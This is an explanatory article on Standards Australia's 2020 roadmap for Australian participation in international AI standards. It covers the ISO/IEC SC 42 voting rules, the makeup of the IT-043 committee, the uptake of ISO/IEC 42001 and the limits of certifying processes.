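# Standards Australia's 2020 roadmap for Australian participation in AI standards

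## What the roadmap is and how a country takes part in AI standards

*Artificial Intelligence Standards Roadmap: Making Australia's Voice Heard* is a report on how Australia should take part in writing technical standards for artificial intelligence. Standards Australia, the country's national standards body, published it on 12 March 2020. The federal Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources commissioned it (Standards Australia, 2020). Standards Australia recommends that Australians put more people and effort into the international committee that writes AI standards, press there for standards that suit Australian concerns such as privacy and fairness, and support this with work within Australia.

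### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a document that sets out agreed specifications, procedures or guidelines. For payment cards, the international standard ISO/IEC 7813 covers the physical card and its layout, and ISO 20022 covers the messages behind a payment, so equipment from different makers and countries can work together. Other standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality management, deal with how an organisation runs itself. Standards are voluntary, but one can become compulsory when legislation refers to it. Australian governments often refer to standards in legislation, according to Standards Australia's *Developing Standards for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the discussion paper that preceded the roadmap.

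The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish most general and electrotechnical standards. Their members are national bodies, one per country. Standards Australia, a non-government not-for-profit, represents Australia at both.

ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, which created a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), in 2017. SC 42 runs JTC 1's programme of AI standards and gives guidance to other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI applications. According to ISO's page for the committee, the American standards body, ANSI, provides the secretariat, and Wael Diab is chair until the end of 2027.

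A country can join SC 42 as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which receives the documents and may comment. Australia is a participating member. A national body relies on a domestic mirror committee to follow the international committee's work and settle the national position, including how to vote. Australia's mirror committee for SC 42 is IT-043. Its members come from government, industry and academia, and consumers also have a seat, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Artificial intelligence*.

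### From proposal to Australian Standard

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives sets out the procedure. A new edition, which ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its members in May, took effect on 5 October 2026. It replaced the previous edition and the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1. Standards Australia wrote the roadmap under earlier rules, but the procedure described below follows the current ones (ISO/IEC, 2026).

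Any national body can propose a project. The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. Participating members then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of those voting. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those in favour must also commit experts to the project. A no vote without a written justification does not count.

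Next, a working group writes the draft. Participating members and some outside organisations appoint its experts, but an expert from a member country acts in a personal capacity and does not speak for the country. The group works by consensus.

When the working group is satisfied with its text, the whole committee receives it as a committee draft, for eight to 16 weeks of comment. Countries have their main chance to change the content at this stage. They send written comments, the committee has to respond to every one, and the chair judges whether there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define partly as "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Consensus does not require unanimity, and a country that keeps objecting has no veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle the question.

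The first formal vote on the full text comes at the enquiry stage. Every national body in ISO and IEC may vote, including those outside SC 42, and they have 12 weeks. The draft passes if it meets two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, from any country, are against.

The count excludes abstentions and votes against that come without technical comments. A country cannot vote yes on condition that the committee makes a change. If it finds the text unacceptable, it has to vote no and give its reasons.

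A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee can send out a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two tests. The committee can make no further technical changes at that point, and ISO and IEC keep any comments for the next revision. A project has 36 months to reach this final stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, or it lapses.

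After publication, each national body may republish the text as its own national standard. This is called adoption, and it can be word for word ("identical") or with local changes ("modified"). Australia recently adopted the international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems on people and societies. Intertek Inform's catalogue entry, *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), lists it as an identical adoption published on 19 September 2025. The prefix AS stands for Australian Standard and does not mean that Australians wrote the document.

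SC 42 also produces technical reports, which are easier to approve. They need only a simple majority of the participating members that vote, because they only give information and cannot contain requirements or recommendations. Seven of the 12 SC 42 projects that Standards Australia tabulated in June 2019 were technical reports.

### What one vote can do

In December 2020, nine months after the roadmap came out, SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers, according to an archived copy of the committee's page at ISO. Those numbers are enough for a worked example of an enquiry ballot under the current rules.

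Suppose that all 31 participating members vote, nobody else does, and every no vote comes with technical comments. The draft needs at least 21 yes votes to reach two-thirds, and it fails if eight members vote no, because that is more than one-quarter. The one-quarter test is harder to pass, since eight no votes would still leave 23 yes votes. To stop the draft, Australia needs at least seven other members to vote no, and its own vote decides the result only if exactly seven do.

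Observers' votes can make a draft harder to block. If all 16 observers vote in favour, the total rises to 47, and eight no votes are well below a quarter. It then takes no votes from 11 participating members to block the draft, by making it fail the two-thirds test.

| Case | Yes | No | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia alone opposes | 30 | 1 | 96.8% | 3.2% | Passes |
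| Seven others oppose, Australia votes yes | 24 | 7 | 77.4% | 22.6% | Passes |
| Seven others oppose, Australia abstains | 23 | 7 | 76.7% | 23.3% | Passes |
| Seven others oppose, Australia votes no | 23 | 8 | 74.2% | 25.8% | Fails |
| Australia and seven others oppose, 16 observers vote yes | 39 | 8 | 74.2% | 17.0% | Passes |
| Australia and ten others oppose, 16 observers vote yes | 36 | 11 | 64.5% | 23.4% | Fails |

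Starting work on a new standard is even harder. If every eligible country voted, an Australian proposal would need 20 others to vote yes, and at least five of the 21 in favour, including Australia, would have to commit experts.

A single vote has little influence at the end of the process, but a country has more leverage earlier. Two participating members can force a meeting on a committee draft if they disagree with the secretariat's plan to move it forward, and one good expert in a working group can write text that the other members later vote on. But a participating member that misses a ballot gets a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks. ISO and IEC also encourage a national body to abstain when it has no expert input or no agreement at home. A thinly staffed mirror committee would therefore leave Australia with a vote but little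 ability to use it, which helps explain why the roadmap deals so much with people.

### How the roadmap came about

The roadmap originated in the May 2018 federal budget, which included a four-year package to strengthen Australia's capability in AI and machine learning. The package included three reports to government, managed by what was then the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science. Data61, the data science arm of the national research agency CSIRO, was responsible for two of them, an ethics framework and a technology roadmap, and Standards Australia was responsible for the third, on standards.

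Standards Australia set up the mirror committee in late 2018 at the request of stakeholders. Australia therefore already had a place in SC 42 when work on the roadmap began, but had yet to decide how to use it.

Standards Australia published the discussion paper in June 2019, with nine questions for the public. It first asked where the needs and opportunities for AI lay, how Australians might use it, and what the country's competitive advantage was. It then asked how far standards should play a part, "if at all", and at what cost and benefit. Respondents who favoured standards could choose Australian Standards, international standards in which Australians have a voice and a vote, or some other approach. They could also say whether standards should focus on technical matters (common terminology, interoperability, security), management systems or governance. Finally, Standards Australia asked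 about the informal standards that organisations already used, what would happen if nobody acted, and whether respondents had anything to add.

The consultation wasn't entirely neutral. A standards body was asking whether the country needed standards, and its executive summary had already presented the exercise to respondents as a way to shape global as well as local responses. Some of the paper's conclusions were also stronger than its evidence. Standards Australia compared eight economies and concluded that all except China had been slow to consider standards for AI, but it also reported that Japan had long seen a need for coordinated international standards, and that a US executive order of February 2019 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue a plan for federal work on AI standards. The case for taking part in SC 42 doesn't depend on that comparison.

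Standards Australia scheduled roundtables for June and July 2019 in Canberra, Adelaide, Brisbane, Perth, Melbourne and Sydney, and took written submissions until 31 July. It planned to finish the roadmap in September, but the report came out about six months later, in March 2020.

On 3 October 2019 the prime minister, Scott Morrison, said in a speech at Sydney Town Hall that in setting global standards "we've not been as involved as we could be", and promised a more active role. Standards Australia quoted the passage in the roadmap's introduction, according to *Australian AI Standards Roadmap*, a summary on the AI-Regulation website.

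Standards Australia's *AI* (2020), a blog post from the end of March, reports that the public wanted assurance that organisations use AI responsibly and govern it well, while businesses wanted building blocks such as risk management tools. This is the organiser's own interpretation of the consultation. Ed Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, made a similar argument at the launch, saying that Australia could find a niche by innovating in keeping with liberal democratic values and responding to what consumers were saying. Industry also supported the roadmap, or at least its largest companies did. The only outsider quoted in the launch press release is the chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia, who welcomed the "deliberately global approach".

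### Goals and contents

Standards Australia gave the roadmap three main goals, which the *Australian AI Standards Roadmap* summary sets out:

1. to make Australian businesses more competitive internationally in responsible AI, and to streamline requirements in areas such as privacy risk management;
2. to see that AI standards take account of diversity and inclusion, ensure fairness and build social trust;
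3. to increase Australia's capacity to develop and share best practice in designing, deploying and evaluating AI systems.

The roadmap's goals are both commercial and social. They are so broad that it would be hard to say when Australia had met them, though the recommendations are easier to check.

After the introduction, section two explains how standards can help manage AI, with examples from the digital economy. Section three describes the work under way in SC 42 and the Australian government's other international commitments. Section four reports the feedback from the consultation, including where Australians thought the country could lead. The last two sections give the conclusions and the recommendations, with who should carry out each recommendation.

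None of those parties had to do so. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI policies. Its entry for the roadmap, *Standards Australia* (2025), lists it as non-binding, with a start in 2019, an end in 2020 and the status "Inactive – initiative complete". Given the dates, "complete" presumably refers to the delivery of the report, not to its recommendations. Standards Australia acknowledged that it depended on others. In a passage that InnovationAus quoted at the time, it said the "litmus test" would be how far industry, community groups, academia and government came together to implement its proposals.

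The recommendations fall into three groups: who takes part in the committees, what the international standards should contain, and what Australia should do domestically.

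## Getting Australians into the committees

Standards Australia based its recommendations on participation on an argument from its 2019 discussion paper. Australia is a net importer of AI. If overseas developers build to international standards, whoever writes those standards influences what Australians can buy. SC 42 was still early in its work, so Australia had a chance to be a "maker" of AI standards and not just a "taker".

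Standards Australia repeated the slogan in the roadmap and named two benefits of taking part. Participation would help create new markets for AI products and services, and it would give Australia a say over the AI it buys "off-the-shelf". Standards Australia considered the second benefit more important. Denham Sadler quotes the main passages in *An Aussie voice in AI standards*.

### Makers and takers

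That ranking seems right, because a country with few AI exporters gains little from easier exports but is still affected by the AI systems it imports. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, described Australia in a 2023 report as a minor consumer of AI systems and an even smaller developer.

But buyers benefit only if vendors follow SC 42's standards, which are voluntary and compete with others. The US standards agency, NIST, published an AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and by then European standards bodies were writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. A vendor could design for the US or European market and pay little attention to ISO and IEC.

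The case for joining early is better supported. According to the United States Studies Centre, the first documents in a field fix the meaning of terms such as "trustworthiness", and later standards, laws and scholarship adopt those meanings. The more people use them, the harder they are to depart from. SC 42 published its standard on AI concepts and terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, so countries that joined later missed the drafting. Under World Trade Organization rules, national standards bodies are also to base their own standards on international ones, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Australia was therefore likely to adopt much of what SC 42 produced whether or not Australians had helped to write it.

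The argument from trade is much weaker. Standards Australia stated in the discussion paper that standards and related technical regulations affect up to 80% of world trade, or US$4 trillion a year, and repeated both figures in the roadmap, as Investing News Network reported. The discussion paper's source is a 1999 OECD working party document. The figures imply total trade of US$5 trillion, roughly the value of the world's goods exports in the late 1990s but only about a quarter of their value in 2019, so the dollar figure was some 20 years out of date. The percentage may still hold, but it covers all kinds of goods, and compulsory regulations as well as standards. It doesn't show how much trade depends on AI standards, or what a country gains by helping to write them.

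### What Standards Australia recommended

Sadler and Investing News Network report four recommendations on participation:

- the federal government should nominate experts to take part in the international work;
- the government should broaden the membership of the mirror committee, IT-043, particularly to sectors such as agriculture and resources;
- the government should cooperate more with world-leading countries;
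- Australian stakeholders should be able to raise concerns about inclusion through IT-043, which would make this a task for Standards Australia itself.

The absence of these sectors was awkward because Standards Australia had named agriculture and mining in its discussion paper among the industries that AI could transform. It had also used farming as one of its four worked examples of AI in Australia, and quoted a company's claim that its software could raise crop yields by up to 25%.

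The government can't fill that gap alone. According to the Australian Industry Group (Ai Group), an employers' association, seats on Standards Australia's committees belong to nominating organisations, which include regulators, universities, unions, consumer groups and industry bodies. A miner's or a farmer's view will be represented on IT-043 only if an organisation from that sector wants a seat and finds someone with the time to fill it. Ministers can encourage organisations to take part, but they can send only their own officials and advisers.

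### Who sits on IT-043

IT-043 doesn't seem to have a public membership list, so it is hard to tell whether agriculture and resources ever got their seats. Privacy doesn't obviously prevent Standards Australia from publishing one, because its *Collection notice committee members* allows it to disclose which employers and nominating organisations were involved in a particular document, and to name committee chairs.

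The members who have appeared in public are mostly specialists in technology and its governance. Aurelie Jacquet chairs the committee. Standards Australia (2024) interviewed another member, Kobi Leins, who works on AI and international law. The Australian Computer Society's *Standards Australia Representatives* lists Steve Nouri, a data scientist, as the society's representative. Harm Ellens, a director of Virtual Ink Australia, is also a member, and the consumer representative brings the number to at least five. None of the five appears to represent farming or mining, but they are too few to judge the whole committee by.

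It is also unclear whether the government, which already had representatives on IT-043 in 2019, nominated more experts after 2020. In early 2024 it appointed Jacquet to a temporary expert group on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which met from February and was due to run until the end of June, according to FST Media. That appointment brought expertise from the standards committee into government, roughly the reverse of what Standards Australia had asked for.

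### Money and partners

The question of who should pay for experts' travel and working hours long predates the roadmap. In 2006 the Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, called for federal funding of Australian participation in international standards work, according to Food Processing's *Productivity commission releases final report into Standards Australia* (2006). The Commission also called for better representation of consumers and small businesses.

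Since the roadmap, the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade has funded *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024), which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published. The paper is a "techdiplomacy playbook" for policymakers and technologists in the Indo-Pacific. It may help delegates negotiate better, but it doesn't fund their attendance.

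There is more evidence of cooperation with other countries. In August 2020 Australia and Singapore signed a digital economy agreement, along with a memorandum on AI that committed both to supporting ethical governance frameworks. Australian representatives also presented official views at the workshops where NIST developed its risk framework. The United States Studies Centre adds that NIST took part in SC 42 through ANSI, in coordination with Japan, EU members and, "to some extent", Australia. This fits the recommendation, although governments with similar interests might well have done the same without it.

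Standards Australia evidently still saw participation as a problem in July 2022, when it published the *Data and Digital Standards Landscape*, a report on AI, data management, information security, the internet of things, cloud computing and smart cities. Standards Australia's *New report a call to arms for industry, government* (2022) summarises the report's message that industry, government and Standards Australia had to work together to fill gaps and influence international standards, or Australia would lose ground to competitors. Ian Oppermann, then chief data scientist of New South Wales and chair of Australia's national committee for JTC 1, mentioned an estimate that the world economy would need up to 4,000 new standards over the next decade, many of them on data and digital technology.

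The roadmap had asked the government to supply experts. Two years later, the new report's first recommendation was instead that Standards Australia "and our expert contributors" must keep giving priority to international work on critical and emerging technologies.

The Australian Government has since taken up the aim, at least in words. Its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (April 2026) includes the goal of embedding Australian values in international AI norms and standards.

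### The Sydney plenary

The most visible result of Australia's participation was SC 42's 16th plenary meeting, which Standards Australia hosted in Sydney from 20 to 24 October 2025. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts to attend. By then SC 42 had published 39 standards and had 45 more in development, up from the six and 22 listed on ISO's page in December 2020. SC 42 had 47 members and observers in 2020 and about 50 in 2025, so the work that Australia has to follow has grown far faster than the number of countries that share it.

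Amazon Web Services and Microsoft sponsored the meeting, Australia's largest event on AI standards, along with BESydney, which brings conferences to Sydney, and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Sponsorship carries no votes in SC 42. Microsoft had also endorsed the roadmap at its launch.

Holding a plenary in Australia makes it cheap for Australians to attend, but only for one week. In the announcement, Jacquet credited the national committee with "shaping and influencing international standards on AI since the very beginning". She dated its experts' work to 2017, but Standards Australia didn't form the committee until late 2018. She also chairs the committee, so she is not a neutral judge of its influence.

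### Attendance and influence

The United States Studies Centre sets out NIST's four levels of engagement with a standards body: monitoring the work, participating by giving input, influencing the main players, and leading by convening or administering the work. Australia has clearly reached the second level. The best evidence that it has gone further is the Centre's remark that Australia initiated ISO's project on AI sustainability. This is some evidence of influence, because Australia had to win other countries' backing for the project. But it is unclear from the remark how much of the Australian idea survived the drafting.

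Better evidence would be a draft passage, an Australian comment asking to change it, and a published standard containing that change. Neither Standards Australia nor the United States Studies Centre gives such an example. Standards Australia's *Registrations are open for our responsible AI management webinar* comes closest, describing Ellens as a contributor to AS ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems. But Ellens may have worked on the Australian adoption, the international text or both. Committees don't normally publish national comments, so Australians may have changed a good deal of text without outsiders being able to trace it. The claim of influence is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

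### Large powers, companies and volunteers

The United States Studies Centre also gives a reason to doubt that a country like Australia can have much influence. Each national body has one vote, but bodies from a handful of countries determine almost every decision in ISO and IEC, and company representatives from those countries do most of the work. The United States, the EU and China all treat standards as a way to promote their values as well as their industries. China's government helps pay for its companies to take part.

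ISO/IEC 22989 is the centre's main example. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way", and mentions human rights once, as an optional consideration. The centre sees American influence in the standard because NIST's framework lists the same attributes of trustworthiness. It also suggests that Chinese influence might explain the vague definitions, since SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, was a senior director at Huawei. Neither inference is strong. Congress had told NIST to align its framework with international standards where appropriate, so NIST may have taken the list from SC 42. The centre also regards the chair as mainly a moderator, and found no significant record of China getting its policy aims into SC 42's standards. Australia belonged to SC 42 for most of the drafting, but there is little evidence that it brought human rights into the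 basic vocabulary.

Staying away from the committees wouldn't weaken the large powers, and Australia would still face pressure to adopt the resulting standards. A more promising response is to concentrate on a few subjects. Among several options for regulation, the United States Studies Centre suggests that Australia could develop AI standards for mining and higher education, where it is a world power, and that other countries might adopt them. If that is right, the resources sector's absence matters more than its place in a list of missing sectors suggests, because mining is one of the few areas where Australian experts would bring knowledge that the larger delegations lack.

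Money also affects who takes part within Australia. Ai Group has about 250 representatives on 350 of Standards Australia's committees, according to the Australian Industry Group's *Broad input crucial for standards development*. Consumer groups have far fewer resources. ACCAN, which represents communications consumers, acknowledged Standards Australia's commitment to consumer representation in its *Standards Australia corporate governance review*, but asked for a larger role in the organisation's governance. Ai Group's total covers committees on every subject, so it doesn't show that companies dominate IT-043. Committees also work by consensus, which gives a lone consumer representative more weight than a simple vote would. But that representative has to read the drafts and attend the meetings, and with 45 projects under way, an unfunded volunteer will miss most of them. Public funding for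 such members would be the obvious remedy, and the Productivity Commission called for something similar in 2006.

Standards Australia launched an independent review of its standards development process in August 2025. RIMPA, an association of records managers, summarises the findings in *Review Calls for Modernisation of Standards Development in Australia* (2026). Stakeholders strongly supported the system but complained about slow development, poor IT systems and inconsistent support, and about representation, governance and conflicts of interest on committees.

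Against the complaint that it is slow, Standards Australia can cite the 509 Australian Standards it published in a recent financial year, the most in over two decades. Each document may still have taken too long, though. The complaint matters less for AI because ISO and IEC set the timetable for SC 42's projects.

The problems with committees affect IT-043 more directly. Ai Group, which welcomed the review, notes that volunteer capacity is declining. It also objects to the strict confidentiality terms that committee members sign. Representatives are unsure what they may tell the organisations that nominated them, so some report back less than they should. As a result, a committee's position may not reflect the views of the sectors it is meant to represent. Adding a farming or mining seat to IT-043 would achieve little under those conditions. One of the review's nine recommendations is to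 strengthen partnerships with nominating organisations. Standards Australia (2026) reported in March that its board and executive were committed to carrying out the recommendations.

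## Trustworthiness, measurement and governance in the international standards

When the roadmap came out, SC 42 was still writing most of its first documents on how to make AI trustworthy, measure it and govern it. Standards Australia's discussion paper gives the stage each project had reached in June 2019, and ISO's project list gives their status in June 2026.

| Document | Subject | June 2019 | June 2026 |
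| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TR 24028 | Overview of trustworthiness | Draft | Published |
| TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | New proposal | Published |
| 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | New proposal (part 1) | Parts 1 and 2 published, part 3 past its enquiry vote |
| 4213 | Measuring performance | Not on the list | Published, with a wider replacement in draft |
| 23894 | Risk management | Approved project | Published as guidance |
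| 38507 | Governance of AI by organisations | New proposal | Published |

### Trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), or TR 24028, appeared in May 2020, two months after the roadmap. It is a 43-page survey of what can go wrong with an AI system and what developers can do about it. It covers threats such as data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), adversarial attacks (altering an input to fool the model) and model stealing, as well as bias, unpredictability and opaqueness. The countermeasures it covers include explanations, testing and points at which a person can step in. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2022) republished the report unchanged.

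A developer can use the survey as a checklist but can't comply with it, because a technical report contains no requirements. "The specification of levels of trustworthiness" is also outside the survey's scope, so a company can't use it to show that a system is trustworthy enough.

TR 24027 deals only with bias. It describes how people's assumptions, data and engineering choices can introduce bias into a system, and how to measure it, for example by comparing error rates between groups. Users still have to decide which kind of fairness matters, because when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model generally can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable positive results for the two groups. SC 42 has since published a document on treating unwanted bias in classification and regression, and has started one on bias in healthcare AI.

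### Measurement

Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs change, for example when a photograph is darker than the ones it learned from. Part 1 of the 24029 series is an overview. Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove that no change within a stated range alters the system's answer. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate from a sample of tests how often the answer changes. With both kinds of method, the user first has to choose the range of changes the system should withstand.

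The series' editor is Arnault Ioualalen, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*. He also runs Numalis, a French company that sells software for checking robustness with formal methods. His editorship shows how a small company with the right speciality can be a "maker" of standards.

The published version of 4213 covers classification, where a model sorts inputs into categories. The draft replacement adds regression, clustering and recommendation.

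An invented example illustrates what such a standard can settle. A company has built a model that flags photographs of skin lesions as possible cancers. In a test on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show cancer, the model flags 80 of the cancers and 45 (5%) of the 900 harmless lesions. The company then tests it on 10,000 photographs, again with 100 cancers, which is closer to what a screening service would see. The model tells the two apart exactly as well as before, again flagging 80 of the cancers and 5% of the harmless lesions, but it now wrongly flags 495 photographs.

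| Metric | What it measures | First test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all photographs judged correctly | 935 of 1,000 (93.5%) | 9,485 of 10,000 (94.9%) |
| Recall | Share of cancers that the model flags | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Precision | Share of flagged photographs that show cancer | 80 of 125 (64%) | 80 of 575 (13.9%) |

Accuracy is high in both tests but is a poor guide, because a model that never flagged anything would score 90% in the first and 99% in the second. Precision depends heavily on the mix of photographs. A company free to pick its own metric and data could therefore advertise a score anywhere from 14% to 95% for the same model. A measurement standard can prevent this by defining each metric and setting conditions for the test data, such as that the model was not trained on them and that they resemble the cases the model will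 be used on. It can also list what the company must report alongside the score.

How results are reported also matters for fairness. Suppose that 80 of the 100 cancers were in patients from cities, and the model found 70 of them (87.5%), but it found only 10 of the 20 in patients from remote areas (50%). The overall recall of 80% does not show this gap. The 50% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 20 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 70%.

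The standard leaves open whether 80% is good enough. If a clinic sends home everyone whose photograph the model doesn't flag, missing one cancer in five is unacceptable. If a dermatologist looks at every photograph anyway and uses the model only to decide which to look at first, 80% may be fine. A committee that writes for every industry can't settle this, so a regulator, a customer or the company itself has to set the pass mark.

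Measurement standards also lag behind the technology. Metrics like these are better suited to a model that sorts photographs than to a chatbot. In June 2026, SC 42 had only just registered its projects on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and on assessing the quality of text that generative AI produces from prompts.

### Governance

In 2019 ISO/IEC 23894 was titled "Risk Management". SC 42 later published it as "Guidance on risk management", so it contains advice and no requirements. An organisation that follows it applies the usual risk management cycle to its AI systems by identifying what could go wrong, judging how likely and serious that is, deciding what to do, and continuing to check.

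ISO/IEC 38507 is for governing bodies, such as company boards. SC 42 worked on it with JTC 1's subcommittee on IT governance, through a joint group that ISO listed in 2020. A board can use the document to decide what it wants AI for, what the organisation's AI policy should contain and how much risk to accept. The board remains accountable for the results when software makes the decisions.

### From the recommendation to ISO/IEC 42001

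None of the 12 projects in 2019 was a management system standard. Lee Hickin of Microsoft Australia said in Standards Australia's launch press release that the roadmap proposed work on one. Such a standard could also address the concerns about inclusion that Australians were to raise through IT-043. Investing News Network lists the impact of AI on work, social inclusion and opportunity among the country's concerns.

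SC 42 did write such a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). Standards Australia adopted it on 16 February 2024. The catalogue entry, Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024), lists the adoption as identical, so Australians could influence the content only before ISO and IEC published it. A single-user copy costs A$242.18, which is little for a bank but may deter the community groups whose concerns Standards Australia wanted to hear.

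### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, whatever its size. It has to do the following:

1. Decide which of its activities the management system covers, and document that scope. The scope can be one part of the organisation.
2. Adopt an AI policy, and make named roles responsible for carrying it out and reporting to top management.
3. Set its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses the likelihood of each risk and the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies.
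4. Choose controls, meaning measures that change a risk, and compare them with the reference list in Annex A. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability". It can leave out a listed control if it gives a reason, for example that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary. Management approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.
5. Assess how each system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies.
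6. Audit itself, have top management review the results, and correct whatever doesn't conform.

The guidance on controls covers nine areas, such as data, suppliers and the system's life cycle. The controls include testing a system before release, monitoring it in operation, keeping event logs and telling people about incidents.

An organisation can do all this without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification body, which audits the management system against the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, now also published, sets requirements for these bodies, and a national accreditation body checks that they are competent.

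A certificate is evidence that an outside auditor found the organisation using the required processes within the stated scope. It does not give a system's error rate or show that the system treats groups equally. The company with the skin cancer model could be certified with a minimum recall of either 80% or 95%, provided it could justify the figure and had followed its own process. A buyer who wants to know how the model performs also needs the test results.

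### What Australia contributed

Australia was one of more than 50 countries whose experts were involved in ISO/IEC 42001, according to Standards Australia (2024). The project editor was Marta Janczarski of Microsoft Ireland, and an official of the German accreditation body led the work on ISO/IEC 42006. Another Microsoft employee, Peter Deussen, edited documents on AI risk management and impact assessment, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Editors assemble text that the working group agrees on, so this doesn't prove that Microsoft decided the content. But Australians held none of these posts, and no public record seems to credit Australia with any particular passage of ISO/IEC 42001.

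### Whether inclusion survived

The final text of ISO 42001 reflects some of the concern about inclusion. Organisations have to consider effects on groups and societies as well as on individuals. *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5*, a guide by the software vendor ISMS.online, interprets this as covering human rights and the needs of children, the elderly and workers. Fairness has its own heading in an annex of possible objectives, but the annex is only informative, so organisations don't have to adopt fairness as an objective.

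None of the standard's headings contains the word "inclusion", but the standard requires organisations to identify "interested parties", a term that covers anyone who believes a decision affects them. Each organisation then decides which of those parties' requirements its management system will address. A lender could list customers with poor English as an interested party and decide not to offer the translated explanations they want, though it would still have to assess how its system might harm them. The standard therefore comes much closer to making organisations think about excluded groups than to making them include those groups. Even this requirement can't be credited to Australia, since many of the other countries would have wanted it too.

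ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, comes closer to the roadmap's aims. An assessor who follows it records who is directly affected, where the system will operate and in which languages, and what benefits, harms and misuse are foreseeable. The standard includes a taxonomy of harms and an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) names fairness among the values that such assessments should support. Australia adopted the standard in September 2025. It is guidance, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't make it compulsory, so a certified organisation can assess impacts another way.

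### Uptake

Few organisations seem to hold certificates so far. In 2024 Harm Ellens, a member of IT-043, estimated that a low single-digit percentage of Australian businesses were preparing for the standard, mostly those that expected US or EU regulation to affect them. He called the evidence anecdotal. Standards Australia's *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event* reports that several Australian financial organisations were working towards the standard and that a handbook for small businesses was in preparation.

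Worldwide figures are no more helpful. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of ISO's annual count, lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but none of its 16 entries is for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. That standard was only a year old at the end of 2024, so its absence doesn't mean much.

More recent evidence suggests slow growth. In April 2026 Sekuro became the first cybersecurity business in Australia to obtain a certificate. Its certifier, BSI (2026), said that only a small number of organisations had one. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in September that the group was one of four certification bodies accredited for the standard by the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand. Australian companies have more than four certifiers to choose from, because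 they can also use those with foreign accreditation, such as BSI, which is accredited by American, British and Dutch bodies.

Demand may still increase. The federal government's guidance for organisations aligns with ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*. In Europe, the standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC's text without changes in March 2026, and standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it as a national standard. Adoption doesn't make it compulsory. Standards are also voluntary under the EU's AI Act, although following those that the EU has recognised for the purpose makes it easier to show compliance. Standards Australia's account of the 2024 event is therefore wrong to claim that the Act "mandates adherence" to standards like this one for high-risk uses.

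### Good paperwork around a bad system

The main criticism of a process standard is that an auditor can certify an organisation whose paperwork is good but whose system is bad. The text of ISO/IEC 42001 lends this criticism some support. The organisation chooses the scope and the risk criteria, and its own management accepts the remaining risk. According to a note to the definition of a control, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

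In the earlier skin cancer example, a good auditor might object if the company never looked at remote patients separately, because the standard requires it to consider effects on groups. If the company found the gap, recorded it, added a warning to the manual and had a manager accept the remaining risk, an auditor would find that harder to fault, even though the model would still miss half the cancers in remote areas.

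The counterargument is that testing also has weaknesses, because a test result describes one version of a system on one set of data, and some AI systems keep learning and change their behaviour in use. A company that monitors its model and follows up complaints may discover the problem with remote patients even if the original test missed it. Its records would also let a regulator or a court establish what its managers knew. This is a good argument for requiring a management system in addition to tests, but it doesn't justify accepting a certificate in place of them. Outsiders also need to see the records to benefit from them, and the standard requires organisations to make their controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

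Standards Australia hasn't always distinguished between following a standard and complying with the law. When it announced the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, it told companies that following the standard would "ensure regulatory compliance", which no voluntary management standard can do. Ellens was more careful. He thought the standard might well be enough for most organisations' internal governance, but that companies which build AI into devices or automate financial recommendations might need to meet other standards, and that legal requirements were a separate matter.

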